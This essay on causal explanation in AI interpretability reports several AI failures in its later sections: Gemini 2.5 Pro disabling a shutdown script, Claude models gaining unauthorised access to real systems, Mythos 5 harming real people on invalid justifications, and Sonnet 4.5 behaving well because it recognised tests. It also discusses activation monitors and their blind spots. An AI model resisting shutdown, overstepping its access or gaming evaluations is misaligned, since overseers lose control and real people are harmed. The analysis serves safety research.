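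Overdetermination can make several circuits fit a network's outputs equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into parts *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Circuits with only *A*, only *B* or both all reproduce every output. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both parts but doesn't decide between the other two. If a researcher sets *A* to 1 when the input is 0, however, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* outputs 0. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both.

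A new kind of intervention can distinguish between candidate explanations when more prompts cannot. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will do this.

The paper makes a strong case that several explanations often fit, but a weaker case that overdetermination is usually the reason. Both the Hydra effect, which the paper cites, and the interchangeable neurons in Yavuz's experiments can occur without overdetermination. Either way, reporting only one of the sets would be misleading.

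### How far the comparison with markets goes

Interpretability researchers can observe what a network does both with and without a suspected cause, whereas economists have to estimate what a share price would have done without an announcement. If the researchers have the model's weights, they can also record every activation, so they don't face the economists' problem of private information or missing news items.

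He and colleagues describe two small networks with different wiring whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way at a chosen time step, so no number of input-output tests at that step could distinguish them. But recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

As in finance, a plausible cause found after the fact may account for little of the effect. But unexplained price moves may reflect things economists can't observe or repeat, so they aren't evidence that the behaviour of language models is unexplainable.

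Causal claims also have an ambiguity particular to networks, because the meaning of "without this head" depends on what the researcher puts in place of the head's output. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation method and comparison prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. Shi and colleagues found that patching the connections of either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than patching the entire model, but not when they used zeros as the replacement values.

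Having many possible sets to choose from also makes a result ambiguous. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 481 million groups of five. If a researcher searches these groups and reports the best one, comparing it with a typical random group is too easy a test, because the best of many random groups will also look impressive. A fairer control would run the same search on a case where the claimed cause is absent.

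### Would strict standards slow exploratory work?

Researchers often discover mechanisms by exploring without a clear hypothesis. Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's backup heads while checking for something else, and a rule allowing only planned tests might have prevented the discovery.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that its framework isn't meant for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. The standards apply once someone presents the result as established. Similarly, an economist can get an idea from a price chart and then test it on other events. This is easier with a network, because a researcher can explore with half the prompts and save the rest for the test.

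The paper also argues that the checks take little compute, since some controls need only one extra run of the model and 20 randomised copies are enough for a test at the 5% level. This is fair for probes and many ablations, but less so for sparse autoencoders, because each control may require training a new one. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end processor to train each autoencoder, so training 20 in sequence would take ten days, and autoencoders for frontier models would need far more compute. One or two controls are still worth running because they can show that a random network does just as well, though they are too few to produce a *p* below 5%.

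## When is a one-cause explanation good enough?

A one-cause explanation can omit most of what produces a behaviour and still serve its purpose. An engineer who wants an alarm for the behaviour can use a less complete explanation than an investigator who has to establish why something went wrong and whether it could happen again. People tend to find one-cause explanations more convincing than the evidence warrants, whatever the purpose.

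### The preference for simple explanations

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) measured the preference for single-cause explanations using invented diseases on an alien planet. Students read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both, while two other diseases caused one each. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

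That choice is reasonable if the diseases are about equally rare, because having two is then less likely than having one. So Lombrozo told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, and 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the two-disease explanation is ten times as likely, but more than a third of the students still preferred the single disease, as did 71% across all versions.

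The students did respond to the numbers, since fewer of them chose the single disease as it became less likely. As a group, they behaved roughly as if they had used the frequencies correctly but had started out believing that the simpler explanation was four times as likely:

Final odds of one cause = 4 × odds implied by the frequencies

If the frequencies favour two diseases by 2 to 1, the final odds still favour one disease by 2 to 1. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. Most of the students (69%) correctly solved a problem that required the same calculation, and those who did were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two-disease explanation.

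In a third experiment, the students saw individual aliens instead of totals. Committing to a simple but unlikely explanation could distort their memory of the evidence, leading them to overestimate how common its disease was. But Lombrozo found that people would accept the complex explanation when the probabilities clearly favoured it, which gives researchers a good reason to state what share of a behaviour their explanation covers.

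The preference for a single cause may be weaker when people are explaining only one effect, as interpretability researchers usually are. The aliens in Lombrozo's study had two symptoms. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports data from 544 adults, who showed only a modest preference for one cause over two that jointly produced a single effect. With another causal structure, people preferred the more complex explanation.

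### Choosing among genuine causes

Even when people know all the causes, they often call just one "the" cause. The philosopher Germund Hesslow argues in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) that this choice depends on an implied comparison. Someone who asks why a barn burned down usually wants to know why it burned that day and not the day before. Oxygen was present on both days, so it doesn't explain the difference, but a dropped cigarette might. The philosopher Schweder similarly argues that the beliefs behind a question determine the comparison, and that the answer implies a claim about what would otherwise have happened.

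In a patching experiment, the researcher explicitly chooses the comparison, and the main cause can depend on that choice. For example, an attention head can be the main cause of the model's choice between "is" and "are" without being the main reason it produces a verb at all.

David Lewis wrote that he had "nothing to say" about the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people pick out one cause. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, replies that people's choices follow regular patterns and often serve a purpose. When an effect needs two causes, people tend to select the one that is rarer or breaks a rule. In one experiment, a secretary could not write down an important message because a staff member and a professor had both taken pens from the desk. Only staff were allowed to take pens, and participants gave the professor's action more causal weight. When either cause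 alone would have been enough, people tend to select the more common one.

A measure that Icard and colleagues proposed in 2017 reproduces both patterns:

Causal strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency

Suppose a fire needs both lightning, which strikes on 1% of days, and dry leaves, which are present on 90%. Each is fully necessary, and each is sufficient only when the other is present. Lightning scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.999, while the leaves score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109. If instead either of two causes with these frequencies were enough on its own, neither would be necessary when both were present. Each cause's score would then equal its frequency, so the more common cause would score higher.

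One purpose Woodward considers for selecting a cause is to show people where best to intervene. But the highest-scoring cause isn't always the easiest to change. For example, people can clear away leaves even though they can't stop lightning. Woodward acknowledges that people sometimes select causes that don't suit their goals. The scores also depend on how often each cause occurs, so the selected cause may change in a new setting even if the underlying relationships stay the same.

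A one-cause explanation is defensible when it identifies what differs between two cases or what someone can usefully change, even if there are other causes.

### Monitoring a behaviour

A monitor only needs a signal that tracks the behaviour. The signal doesn't have to cause the behaviour, just as a barometer reading can predict a storm without causing it. The monitor's usefulness depends on how many cases it catches, how many false alarms it gives, and whether it still works in new situations.

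A signal that is easier to interpret may not be more reliable. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report that classifiers built on a few sparse-autoencoder features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data, although the team had expected them to. They also warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, but miss a model that deceives strategically.

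A parallel cause matters for monitoring if it can lead to harmful actions without the signal that the monitor detects. If 80% of harmful actions involve a particular direction, and the monitor catches 95% of those but none of the rest, it catches 76% of all harmful actions. On a test set containing only actions that involve the direction, it would appear to catch 95%.

Demand for such monitors is growing because models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors that read internal activity, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

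### Changing a behaviour

To change a behaviour, an engineer may need only one direction that works, as long as someone measures its side effects. For example, steering Gemma towards refusal also made it refuse almost all harmless requests.

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but partly because it recognised the tests and deliberately behaved well. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single direction associated with being tested, which they had found using one pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues cite this as a case in which a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough.

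The 8% is an accurate estimate of how the model behaves outside tests only if the steering removed its awareness of being tested and had no other effect on its conduct. Nanda and colleagues consider this hard to verify. Steering with several other directions stopped the model from mentioning the test but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The model may still have recognised the test in those cases, or the direction that increased blackmail may have had a side effect. Steering with random directions of the same strength would be a useful control, as would checking the steered model's conduct on ordinary tasks.

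### Claiming that a fault is gone

Suppose engineers suppress one direction and a fault that appeared in 10% of test runs disappears from the next 300. If the fault still had a true rate of 1%, 300 runs without it would occur only about 5% of the time, so the fix has probably worked on runs like these.

The same test runs should reveal a backup that takes over immediately, but not a parallel cause that acts only in other situations, so the fault could remain even though the test results are correct. A model that recognises the tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did, could also show a fault rate of zero without any fix.

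Nanda and colleagues describe a successful fix that needs careful wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, occasionally even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the task or comply. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

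The unclear priority was therefore necessary for the resistance in this set-up. If another cause had been enough by itself, some resistance should have remained. But the model's tendency to put the task first was probably necessary too. Clarifying the prompt fixes the problem wherever someone remembers to do it, but leaves that tendency in place.

### Finding the root cause of an incident

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey said that it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of its situation influenced it.

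Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

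In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) pointed to the misconfiguration and wrote that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic had already given a broader explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

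A separate incident supports the broader explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A model can therefore take such actions without a misconfiguration. The model took no such actions in the other 34 runs, so internet access alone wasn't sufficient to cause them.

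The incidents seem to have required both that the models had access to real systems and that they were willing to act against them. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards. Correcting any one of these might have prevented the harm, but calling one the root cause could suggest that the others need no attention. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) avoids this by referring to "contributing causes". It also says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

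The model's willingness is harder to explain. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, studied the model's actions and written reasoning, and questioned it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid.

Two results together suggest that the model's stated reason for attacking, that nobody real would be affected, was not necessary for the attacks and so is not the whole explanation. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI also found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, though this is weaker evidence if the model didn't believe what it was told.

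These experiments can rule out some explanations without locating a cause inside the network. Anthropic's "motivated reasoning" also describes conduct, which could have many internal causes. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications make misbehaviour harder to analyse, and they recommend treating the misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

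Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated test, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Researchers could try suppressing the models' awareness of the test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If the suppression worked and attacks stayed rare, that would be evidence for better training.

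### How much of the mechanism needs explaining?

Some researchers doubt that people can understand the mechanisms of large models at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare a modern model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing individual molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so a paragraph probably couldn't capture its behaviour. A short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

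Critics of one-cause explanations cite a study of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to perform a task, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The critics argue that an explanation crediting one neuron or circuit will usually fail when conditions change.

The argument from size is strong against a short explanation of an entire model but weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour. Most of what a model has learned is irrelevant to whether it writes "is" or "are", and about 200 MLP neurons were enough to control that choice in Llama. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an explanation can fit almost every test prompt and still fail on a rare one that matters.

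Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to make models safer. Studying these patterns avoids attributing a behaviour to one neuron. But if a pattern is a single direction, researchers still have to check for side effects and for other directions that produce the same behaviour.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a less sweeping conclusion in December 2025. They think near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, partly because self-repair makes causal experiments hard to interpret. They don't want such research to stop, but they want to judge it by whether it helps with concrete tasks. By that standard, a one-cause explanation is good enough if it works on the task and the task is a good stand-in for the real goal.

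The task used to test a one-cause explanation has to match the claim. Nanda and colleagues point out that if a single direction mediates refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. This is a fair test of whether the direction is useful for controlling refusal, but a direction can pass it even when other directions also control refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues found.

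Cammarata is more optimistic and expects the mechanisms themselves to be readable. If so, a one-cause explanation could serve as a summary that others check against the full mechanism, including any backups the summary leaves out. But with thousands of readable causes, people would have to choose which to mention, and the right choice would still depend on what they wanted to compare or change.
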